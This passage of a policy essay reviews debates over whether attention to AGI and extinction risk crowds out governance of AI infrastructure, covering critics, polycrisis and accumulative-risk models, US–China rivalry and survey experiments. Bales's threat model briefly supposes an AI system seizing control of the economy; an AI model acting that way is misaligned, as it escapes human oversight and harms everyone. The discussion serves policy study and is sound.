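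None of this shows that the warnings are false. A financial interest is a reason to discount a company's word and look for evidence from people who do not share the interest. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics who did not work for a company. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had AI companies.

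Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the industry imposed. O'Sullivan shares Ball's suspicion of the companies, but his history of the idea shows that they did not invent it, even if they made it famous. He traces talk of superintelligence from the mathematician Irving John Good in the 1960s, through a small group of futurists around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, published a year before OpenAI was founded.

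Alexander's evidence is strong against the accusation that the warnings are a deliberate trick. It is much weaker against the complaint about their effects, because a sincere warning takes up as much newspaper space as an insincere one and can bring as much influence. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, accept that the companies' calls to slow down may be self-serving and that dismissing the danger could still be catastrophic.

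### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". The concept leads lawmakers to imagine a single powerful agent and write rules to restrain it, while giving less attention to the wider digital economy. A compute threshold, for example, puts duties on companies that train large models, so a company that owned most of the world's data centres but trained no models would never have to meet them.

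Mueller's *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) rejects "AI" as a useful name for what governments should regulate. He argues that what people call AI is a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. This is a problem for other critics, because if AI is not a sensible object of regulation, AI infrastructure may not be one either, since cloud data centres also store photographs and run payrolls. Mueller's view points towards general rules on cloud services, data and competition, without a special category for AI. AI Now keeps the category but also wants a wider view. Its *Artificial Power* summary proposes asking whether OpenAI's unaccountable power, with its links to Microsoft's monopoly, is good for society, instead of whether ChatGPT is useful.

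Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned with what researchers aim for. They describe six "traps" that talk of AGI makes worse:

- a false impression that people agree on the goal
- bad science, because vague goals are hard to test
- political choices that pass for technical ones
- goals that researchers adopt because of luck or incentives, not merit
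- reliance on a system's generality as a way to postpone hard decisions
- the exclusion of other disciplines and of affected communities

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat ownership of infrastructure as a problem of exclusion. Current work towards AGI relies on enormous computing power, and even top universities have only a fraction of what large companies can use. The companies therefore have the most say over the field's goals, and the goal they favour requires still more computing power. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend spreading computing resources more evenly across different goals and approaches.

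They do not measure how much of the inequality is due to AGI, and they acknowledge that unequal resources affect all AI research. The pursuit of AGI cannot explain all of the concentration of ownership, because Google and Meta would need large data centres for their other businesses anyway.

The same paper concedes that a better definition of AGI might avoid the traps. But it argues that people often embrace AGI because they want one goal to unify the field, which conflicts with pursuing many specific goals. It also argues that the words "general" and "intelligence" encourage hype however carefully anyone defines them. The paper does not oppose shared goals in principle, and it accepts that climate change may require one.

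Salvaggio, a co-author, has applied the traps to governments. He notes that trade unions have had little say in discussions of AGI, although most people in those discussions expect it to transform work. AI Now makes a similar point about nurses and parents, who have had to fight for a say in how hospitals and schools use AI. If AGI is about to remake everything, technical experts can seem to be the authorities on medicine and education too.

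### What changes if AGI is near

Many of these writers support their case by arguing that AGI is far off. O'Sullivan says that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. AI Now cites a survey in which 84% of respondents thought the neural networks behind today's large models were insufficient for AGI. It also relies on scholars who say that such models can only reflect or remix what people have already made. That claim is now very hard to defend, because AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October 2026. Some of the arguments depend on such claims more than others.

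| Argument | Does it need AGI to be a myth or far off? | What changes if AGI is near |
|---|---|---|
| AGI talk uses up time | Partly. Time is limited either way, but calling the risk hypothetical makes it easier to put last. | AGI has a stronger claim on the time, and critics have to argue about shares. |
| AGI ends other arguments | No. The flaw is in comparing the whole value of AGI with the cost of one rule. | The promised benefits become more believable, so the argument becomes harder to resist. |
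| Companies gain as guardians | No, except where a critic says the industry made the danger up. | Private control of a dangerous technology becomes more worrying. |
| AGI misdirects rules and research | Mueller's version mostly does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' worries about vague goals and exclusion do not. | Rules for autonomous systems have a real object, but they still leave the cloud market untouched. |

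Toscano's comparison works best if the danger is real, because Tilly's racketeer both creates the danger and sells protection from it. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise treats the technology as extremely dangerous and objects to companies deploying it without the public's consent. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI leads to extinction. O'Sullivan has doubts about AGI but says his proposals for sharing control of technology do not depend on whether it arrives.

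AI Now, too, expects that AGI, if achieved, would further concentrate power in the companies that already control data and computing. Someone who accepts that and also thinks AGI is close has more reason to ask who owns the data centres. A critic could still object to discussions of AGI that leave out ownership, without wanting people to talk about AGI any less.

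## The case that the two concerns support each other

Many people who worry about AGI don't think they have to choose between that concern and the governance of AI infrastructure. They argue that alarm about AGI brings more people to AI policy of every kind, that decisions about infrastructure now will limit what governments can do later, and that concentrated power could itself lead to catastrophe. If AGI is coming soon, there is also little time to influence who will own the computers it runs on.

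Only the argument about alarm bears directly on crowding out, because if it is right, attention to one subject will increase attention to the other. The other arguments are reasons to care about both subjects, but a minister who cares about both can still spend the whole year on one.

### A larger audience

*Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), an early reply to *Nature*'s editorial, objects that the critics seem to assume, "absurdly", that people can't worry about two things at once. Research on climate change and COVID-19 mostly supports this objection for worry, but not for attention, since people talked much less about the climate once the pandemic began. For the two concerns to support each other, attention to AGI would therefore have to lead to attention to infrastructure.

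Concern about AGI may spill over into concern about infrastructure, much as Zhu found that coverage of the deficit and the war raised concern about the recession. For example, a senator who starts to worry about AGI has to learn how companies train models, where the computers are and who can switch them off. The senator may hire staff who understand these things, and they can then work on a bill about the cloud market.

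This depends on whom the senator listens to. Alarm about AGI raises the standing of the people who warn about it. If they care about who owns AI infrastructure, its governance gains influential allies. If they think ownership is a side issue, they will use the extra attention to say so. Newspapers also tend to assign each reporter a subject, so a technology reporter's story on AGI may at first replace one on data centres, even if the editor later hires more staff.

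In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) argue that policymakers pay more attention to experts who agree, which gives the two camps another reason to work together. They cite three earlier technologies. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, set shared standards for recombinant DNA research. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed on concrete goals and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarrelled bitterly in public in 2003, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly.

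Three selected cases are weak evidence, and neither of the two successes was about who should own a technology. But Stix and Maas build a practical proposal on them. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Similarly, a person who fears extinction and a person who fears monopoly could support the same rule for different reasons.

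### Decisions that are hard to reverse

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, calls choices path-dependent when earlier decisions have made some options more expensive than others. Lock-in is the stricter case in which earlier decisions have effectively removed the alternatives. AI infrastructure creates a lot of inertia because it is expensive and long-lasting. One expert in the study fears that AI will keep companies competitive longer than they otherwise would be, and compares this to fracking, which gave producers access to huge new reserves.

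Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, apply the idea to AI policy. They argue that people who worry about the distant future should pay attention to present policies, research directions and collaborations, because these could significantly affect that future, and that people who work on present problems could benefit from long-term forecasts. Price uses their argument to recommend a joined-up approach, and adds that dividing the work too strictly would be inefficient.

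Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, explain why this connection is easy to miss. People use "long-term" both for advanced AI that does not exist yet and for effects far in the future. When they treat the two as the same, they overlook the long-term effects of AI that already exists. For example, a company can build a data centre for today's models and still be using the site and its power lines when much more capable models arrive.

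This argument supports a rule more strongly when the decision it governs would be harder to undo. Owners replace chips every few years, so a mistake about who may buy them is partly correctable. A power plant or a merger is much harder to reverse. Long contracts are in between. Anthropic's agreements to rent computing power from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, for example, run through the mid-2030s. Rules on cloud prices are the least urgent by this standard, because a regulator could change the prices later unless the companies had become too powerful to regulate.

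Government institutions are path-dependent too. *Foundations for the Future* (2021) argues that how a government sets up a new AI body, including its purpose and capacity, will shape later politics. It also argues that nobody can forecast well which bodies will be needed. Stix and Maas likewise think AI policy will become more rigid as public perceptions and interests settle.

Critics can also use this argument. An agency created to test models for extinction risk will hire people who know how to test models, and may still have few economists ten years later. *Expert Assessment* describes a similar "governance lock-in" in environmental policy, where regulators concentrate on AI's direct effects and neglect its wider ones. Path dependence is a good reason to govern infrastructure early, but it also makes a mistaken emphasis on AGI more harmful.

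Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, list path dependence as one of the assumptions that the "ethics" and "alignment" camps appear to share. (They use "alignment" to mean work on making AI do what people want.) But the shared worry they describe is about flaws in the technology's design, and someone could want to fix those flaws early without a view on who should own a data centre.

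### Catastrophe without a single disaster

Most accounts of existential risk describe a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this "decisive" risk and contrasts it with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares the process to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

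She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040 that involves no superintelligence. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a handful of technology conglomerates hold most AI capabilities. The richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Surveillance is everywhere, and convincing fakes are so common that people no longer know what to believe. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

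If Kasirzadeh is right, there is little distinction between present harms and existential risk, and some rules that critics want for other reasons would also reduce the chance of catastrophe. She proposes central oversight of advanced AI development and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system.

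Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread, but not that recovery would be impossible, and most of the disrupted economies did recover. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks the complexity is realistic and calls for better monitoring and simulations, but she leaves open how anyone would know a dangerous threshold was near. Her scenario is a reason to investigate accumulative risk, but it gives little idea of how likely that risk is.

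The scenario also involves AI infrastructure less than it first seems to. Concentrated ownership makes inequality worse, but the collapse starts when hackers attack power grids, which they could do however many companies owned the data centres. Kasirzadeh's argument supports attention to present harms in general more than it supports any particular rule for the cloud market.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, connects ownership with catastrophe more directly. He argues that AI could cause several harms at once, and that these could worsen one another and together be catastrophic. They interact mainly by weakening society's ability to respond. For example, inequality can cause unrest that weakens governments, and it can protect the rich so well that they have little reason to act.

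One of Bales's three routes to catastrophe is extreme concentration of power. Unequal access to AI gives its benefits to a few people, companies and countries. Disinformation and weakened institutions then make it harder to intervene, for instance with anti-monopoly policies, and those with the best access keep gaining power. Bales counts this as an existential catastrophe if it becomes permanent, even if nobody dies, because it would destroy humanity's chance of a much better future.

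Another of his routes is a takeover by AI itself. If a few organisations already control most of the economy, an AI system working for one of them starts with a great deal of power. It would need less skill to seize the rest, and would risk less in trying. Someone worried only about losing control of AI therefore has a reason to care about market power too.

Bales doesn't claim any of this is likely. He compares his method to that of NASA planners, who study failures plausible enough to matter without proving they will happen. Price uses NASA as a warning. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers said cold weather could make its seals fail, and managers overruled them. Managers had aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while NASA engineers surveyed afterwards estimated the risk at about one in 100.

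Price's slogan for his principle about very bad outcomes is "big bang, low bar". He concludes from it that people who want to set extinction aside have to be almost certain they are right, while people who want to keep it on the agenda need only show that it is a real possibility.

One objection is that the principle would forbid almost anything if someone described a bad enough result. Price replies that experts' estimates of the probability of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If permanent concentration of power would be nearly as bad as extinction, the same low bar should apply to it, and a government could not ignore ownership just because the danger was unproven. But Price's reply is harder to apply to concentration of power, because neither he nor Bales offers comparable estimates for a catastrophe that begins with who owns computing power.

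People also disagree about what "existential" means. The philosophers whose analysis of the distraction argument appears below propose using it mainly for extinction, which would exclude a permanent monopoly. Safety advocates who use this narrow definition may not accept that they share Bales's concern.

### Ownership when time is short

Suppose a competition authority needs five years to investigate a cloud company and win in court. If AGI is 20 years away, the authority can wait a decade and still finish before AGI arrives. If AGI is six years away, it has to start within a year. If AGI is three years away, it is too late for that remedy, and only faster measures, such as conditions on new contracts or building permits, would help. A short timeline makes ownership a more urgent problem but rules out some of the usual remedies.

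The argument assumes that whoever owns the computing power when AGI arrives will be hard to displace. That is plausible if AGI helps its owners earn more, build more and influence politics. Bales describes this kind of self-reinforcing advantage, but he doesn't argue from short timelines, and his model assumes that change will be slow enough for people to keep up. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* also warns that AI could concentrate power in technology companies and lock in far more extreme global inequality.

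People with short timelines may see ownership as urgent and still oppose spreading it. If they expect a dangerous system within three years, they may think a few large owners are easier to supervise than many small ones.

*We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that both camps face the same opponent because the harms each fears come from the power of AI companies. It calls for a coalition against those companies. But the essay focuses mainly on OpenAI and DeepMind, and OpenAI rents most of its computing power. A coalition could restrain those two developers and still have little effect on Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia.

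### The distraction argument, premise by premise

The most careful case against the critics is by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the distraction argument from editorials, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment; more dominance of policy debates by technology executives, who argue for self-regulation; company messages that direct public debate towards future risks; and laws that focus on future AI.
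2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their coauthor Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The paper is therefore not from a neutral party, but its reasoning is easy to check.

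They accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion. But they think ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than talk of extinction does, since it increased both investment and fear. This objection succeeds, because a rise in both is not evidence that fear caused the investment. They are less convincing when they add that greater investment could pay for work on present harms. Most of the money in the AI boom goes to companies that want to build and sell AI, and a larger industry gives regulators more to do without increasing their budgets.

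In response to the claim that executives dominate the debate, Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They add that executives in other industries have long had great influence, and that tobacco and energy companies gained it while playing down the risks of their products. Companies therefore don't need frightening warnings to be powerful, but such warnings could still add to their power, so the objection succeeds only in part. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that a campaign for self-regulation could distract from present harms.

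The paper's reply about company messages is its weakest. It mentions that Google's chief executive called biased and inaccurate output from the company's Gemini image generator "unacceptable" in 2024, and that whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. One apology is weak evidence of what companies usually tell legislators. A company could also talk freely about distant dangers in public while keeping its staff quiet about specific ones. The paper is right that frightening the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation. It also concedes that abstract talk about future systems could cause some distraction if it played down current harms.

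On legislation, they cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as future dangers. These examples refute the claim that politicians deal only with future AI. But the future-focused work still took legislative time, because California's legislature had to debate and pass the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom could veto it. The examples of present harms also weren't mainly about infrastructure, and a state that passes laws on deepfakes may still be ignoring the cloud market.

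Swoboda and colleagues dispute the second premise, arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. They suggest that thinking about a very large risk leads people to consider the many ways it could come about. They also cite indicators collected by the researcher Erich Grunewald, suggesting that interest in present harms stayed steady or grew. In survey experiments, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about extinction did not lower concern about present harms.

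This defeats the premise as they wrote it, because the four effects could all occur without distracting anyone. But most critics don't need so strong a premise. They could say that the effects usually cause some distraction, which a few examples of politicians doing both things would not refute. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be "some" distraction in practice. For instance, removing bias from training data might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction, so people who work on one problem may have less time for the other.

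The reconstruction also neglects two of the critics' better arguments. It omits the claim that AGI's promised benefits make every present harm look small, and it treats the shortage of time only as an objection to the second premise. The paper shows that critics have asserted more than they have proved about present harms. It does much less to settle whether AGI talk displaces scrutiny of infrastructure, a question it never examines separately.

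### What the critics can answer

AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects only to the "outsized attention" that AGI and superintelligence receive. Showing that the two concerns are compatible does not answer this objection, which is about how much attention each receives. Suppose a legislative committee has time for one major AI bill each session, and every member supports both a bill on testing advanced models and a bill on competition in cloud services. If the members choose the testing bill every session, the cloud bill never advances, even though they all support it.

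Stix and Maas acknowledge that the kind of agreement they propose, which avoids the question of why people want a rule, can break down suddenly when circumstances change. A safety advocate who supports limits on data centres in order to slow AI down might abandon them if they became convinced that AI is safe, while a neighbour worried about electricity bills would still want them. The agreement can also be so vague that it has no effect. For example, both camps could sign a statement that AI should not concentrate power and then disagree about whether to block a merger. Stix and Maas think such an agreement would discourage debate without producing a policy.

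Critics can also doubt how much of infrastructure governance safety advocates would support. People who fear AGI have a reason to want a public register of large data centres, because it would help a government find out who was training a dangerous model, but they have much less reason to spend time on a rule about who pays for a new power line. Bristow and colleagues report a worry among alignment researchers that work on present harms alone may be like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Stix and Maas acknowledge that someone who expects much larger changes later may discount near-term problems.

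Support with a limited motive can still be useful, since a legislator's vote counts the same whatever the reason for it. Such support would help most with rules that also make dangerous AI easier to find or stop. For rules on household bills or fair access to cloud services, critics would need allies who care about those things for their own sake.

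## Views that blame something other than AGI

Some writers agree that attention is limited but don't think AGI uses it up. Several say rivalry with China displaces both AGI safety and rules on infrastructure. Schneier and Sanders think fights over data-centre sites draw attention away from ownership and wealth. Some safety advocates think AGI itself is neglected.

### Rivalry with China

The argument that America must not restrain its technology companies is older than the public debate about AGI. Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony called US technology companies a "key asset for America" and warned that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese ones. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, treats this as an early case of the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must drop any rule that might slow its AI industry, or a rival will dominate.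 He argues that lawmakers who accept this come to treat a choice with several reasonable answers as a question of national survival.

According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the race with China was a key argument against a federal data protection law, a broad AI accountability bill and a 2022 package of antitrust reforms for the technology industry. The antitrust package is the most relevant because it concerned market power and came before ChatGPT made AGI a popular subject. AI Now doesn't show that the argument about China defeated the package.

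Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 article by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu, follows the race argument through later disputes. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its 2025 advice to the Trump administration, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Liu that the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement".

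On 21 May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order that would have let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. He said that America was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the order, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. But the White House released a version of the order on 2 June, according to Lawfare.

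Lawmakers can also reject the argument that state AI regulation would make America lose to China. Supporters of a ten-year ban on such regulation made that argument in 2025, and the House passed the ban. The Senate then voted it down 99 to 1, as Glickman, Kak and Myers West recount in *The Great AI Grift* (2026).

Rivalry with China has even produced some rules on AI infrastructure. Since 2022 the US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, which limits who can use that infrastructure. The restrictions closed off a large market, and AI Now describes Nvidia and Oracle as deeply unhappy about them. Fear of China therefore seems to make it easier to adopt rules that keep foreign rivals out, but harder to adopt rules that limit the US companies that own the infrastructure.

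Whether that is a mistake depends partly on whether large, lightly regulated companies keep a country ahead. Glickman and her coauthors, two of whom run AI Now, doubt that they do, based on the history of computer chips. From the 1980s, American chipmakers warned of disaster if Japan won, and three administrations gave them subsidies, favourable trade deals and exemptions from antitrust law. Intel came to monopolise the field, then stagnated, and in 2025 the government took a 10% stake to shore it up. Intel is only one company, and its own poor investment decisions contributed to its decline, but it is still a useful counterexample to the idea that protecting a national champion from competition law keeps it strong.

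### The fight over data-centre sites

Schneier and Sanders argue that AI companies' opponents are focusing on too small a target. By the essay's figures, the market for enterprise software is about twice what US companies are spending on data centres in 2026. AI companies want to capture the value of whole industries, including design, management and legal services. Schneier and Sanders suspect the companies would rather argue about how fast they build than about how people should use AI in those fields.

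The essay compares what companies spend with what they hope to earn, but the two are connected. Companies build data centres to sell AI to businesses, so blocking enough data centres would also limit how much of the software market AI could take over. The essay argues more convincingly that opponents probably can't block enough. They seem to do best against early, speculative proposals that might never have gone ahead anyway, while well-funded projects can outlast the opposition.

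Schneier and Sanders also think data centres get too much of the blame for high energy prices and emissions. They say the war between the US and Iran has had a more visible effect on energy prices, and heating buildings produces 10% of global carbon emissions, far more than AI does. These comparisons use national and global totals, so a household near a large data centre may still have good reason to worry about its own electricity bill.

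The essay's remedies include a tax on AI computation, state regulation, public financing of elections and "Public AI" (systems that the public controls). The siting fights displace these only if people who now attend planning meetings would otherwise campaign for something like a computation tax. Schneier and Sanders give no evidence that they would, and many might have stayed at home. One reader of Schneier's blog replied that most people already know about the concentration of wealth and see limits on data centres as "the only knob we have" to reduce it. If that view is common, local campaigns could bring people to the larger issue, and the essay calls these campaigns a starting point.

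Schneier and Sanders also object to "hyperbolic discussion of AI superintelligence" in election campaigns, so someone could agree with them about data centres and with the critics about AGI.

### AGI as the neglected subject

In June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told a House committee that America was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, meaning an economic, military and geopolitical advantage from AI. The second was towards superintelligence, and he thought it got less attention because it was harder to understand. In his written testimony, he added that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". He wanted the government to test advanced models for the risk of losing control of them, and to be open to a narrow agreement with China.

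Beall's view does little to address concerns about ownership. He recommended "deregulation and acceleration" for the commercial race. When a member asked about state AI laws, he said thousands of them would slow America down, and that ideally federal safety rules would override them.

Beall gave no figures for how much attention each race gets, and the hearing is mixed evidence. In the transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), at least four of the 14 members who asked questions raised the possibility of AI escaping human control. One of them, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and announced a bill that would require AGI to follow human values. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* said that this level of awareness would have been unthinkable months earlier, though it noted the hearing's focus on beating China.

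Members also asked about infrastructure, but mostly about how to get more of it or keep it from China. Ritchie Torres mentioned TSMC and ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and has no competitors in making them. Both companies have extraordinary market power, but he asked how soon China could match them. Jill Tokuda asked whether companies such as Anthropic should invest in the power grids and other public systems they rely on. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the company worked closely with local communities and was looking for ways to do more. Nobody asked about competition law or the power of cloud companies. But the committee exists to study rivalry with China, so its questions are weak evidence of what Congress as a whole neglects.

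### What each view predicts

Researchers should find different things in the news, in hearings and in legislation depending on which of these views is right. The first row gives the critics' original claim for comparison.

| View | News | Hearings | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI talk crowds out infrastructure | Coverage of infrastructure falls below its expected level as coverage of AGI rises | Members ask about future systems more than about owners | Rules for advanced models advance while rules on ownership stall |
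| Rivalry with China displaces both | Competition gets more coverage than safety or market power | Members ask how to win, and treat chips and electricity as supplies | Export controls and subsidies advance, while safety and competition rules both stall |
| Siting fights displace ownership | Many stories about land, water and bills, few about cloud contracts | State and local bodies examine sites, and few examine market power | Limits on construction advance without new taxes or competition rules |
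| AGI is the neglected subject | Products, business and rivalry get far more coverage than loss of control | Superintelligence seldom comes up, or mainly as a race to win | Few binding rules deal with loss of control |

The best way to test the critics' claim against the claim about China is to compare how safety rules and infrastructure rules fare. Safety rules should do relatively well if AGI talk is displacing infrastructure governance, but both should fail if rivalry with China is displacing them. AGI talk also can't explain why competition rules were weak before lawmakers were paying attention to AGI.

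Researchers have to count siting and ownership separately to test Schneier and Sanders's claim. Different views could also be right in different places, since debate may be mostly about China in Congress and mostly about electricity bills in a county council.

### "Win the race to AGI"

In practice, people often combine the argument about China with the argument about AGI. If the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage, and China is close behind, a rule that delays development by a few months could let China gain that advantage instead. The urgency depends on both parts of the argument, because the same delay might mean only some lost sales if AGI weren't at stake, and such a powerful technology would be a reason to go slowly if there were no rival.

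*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a congressional commission that in 2024 called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. At the 2025 hearing, Torres used the same comparison, said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably become the superpower of the century, and then defended tax credits for clean energy. Clark told him that without energy "we lose this race", and said the AI industry would need 50 gigawatts by 2027. Glickman and colleagues argue that this reasoning makes any restraint on corporate power look unpatriotic.

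A committee might drop a bill on cloud competition because its members fear that China will reach AGI first. If it took both the fear of China and the belief in AGI to stop the bill, removing either would have saved it, so each is fully to blame. If either alone would have been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing. Counting how often members mentioned China and AGI wouldn't show which case applied.

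The Biden administration is an example of this difficulty. *Axios* reported that its senior officials privately said every move was meant to keep China from winning in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the passage, which includes the line "Nothing else matters, they basically said". By Liu's account in Transformer, key officials feared that China would reach AGI first. The *Axios* report looks like strong evidence that China was the cause, but a critic of AGI talk could also cite it.

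It is doubtful that China's government is trying to win such a race. Krishnamoorthi told the hearing that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". Liu found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in AI+, China's main national AI strategy, and the country's latest five-year plan promises only to explore ways of developing AGI. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China doesn't yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked with Liu on the research behind the article, argues that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If he is right, a US rule that slowed all of them equally would not change their order in the race, though a false belief about China can still stop a bill from passing.

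The argument about China can evidently influence policy without a short AGI timeline. Under President Trump, several officials have rejected the idea that AGI is close. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called it "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". The administration has still sped up data-centre construction and discouraged state AI laws in the name of global dominance.

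Beliefs about AGI seem to matter more for export controls. Biden officials who feared that China would build AGI first wanted to deny China advanced chips. Sacks thought America would win if the world used American technology, and preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips.

The two arguments conflicted most clearly over the proposed ban on state AI laws. The ban's supporters said that state laws would help China. At the hearing, Clark predicted that extremely powerful AI would arrive within about 18 months. He said that because there was so little time to act, states should keep the option of regulating AI unless Congress passed a federal framework.

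## Does reading about extinction lower concern about present harms?

Critics sometimes claim that people who read that AI could end humanity will worry less about the harm AI already does. This distraction hypothesis is the easiest version of the crowding-out argument to test, because researchers can choose at random who reads the warnings. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran such experiments with 10,800 people and found no consistent sign of distraction. The experiments covered present harms in general, though, not who owns AI infrastructure.

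### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three studies in 2024 with the same basic design. They recruited participants through Prolific, an online research platform, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. Study 1, in February, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. Nobody took part in more than one study. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered the studies, recording their 69 hypotheses in advance.

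One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each one. Hoes and Gilardi call this measure "capability", but they came to suspect that it mixed up how probable an outcome was with how serious it would be. In Study 2, they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures.

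The table shows how reading about extinction changed the ratings. Each number in brackets is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. With 69 tests and the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce three or four "significant" results, so these p-values include a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
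|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28 (<0.005) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 | +0.18 (<0.005) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| The same, 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

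The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but not as less capable of causing immediate harm. The rating for immediate harm rose in Study 1, but it rose less in Study 3, and that increase was no longer significant after the correction. The experiments therefore give only weak support to the opposite theory, that alarm about AGI spreads to other problems with AI.

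Participants in Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though human extinction would be far worse than biased software. Some may have taken "impact" to mean something other than the size of the loss.

### The result that pointed towards distraction

In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did, a difference of about 5% of the scale's length. The p-value was below 0.005 before correction and 0.051 after, so the result narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold. That narrow miss is not evidence that reading about extinction had no effect.

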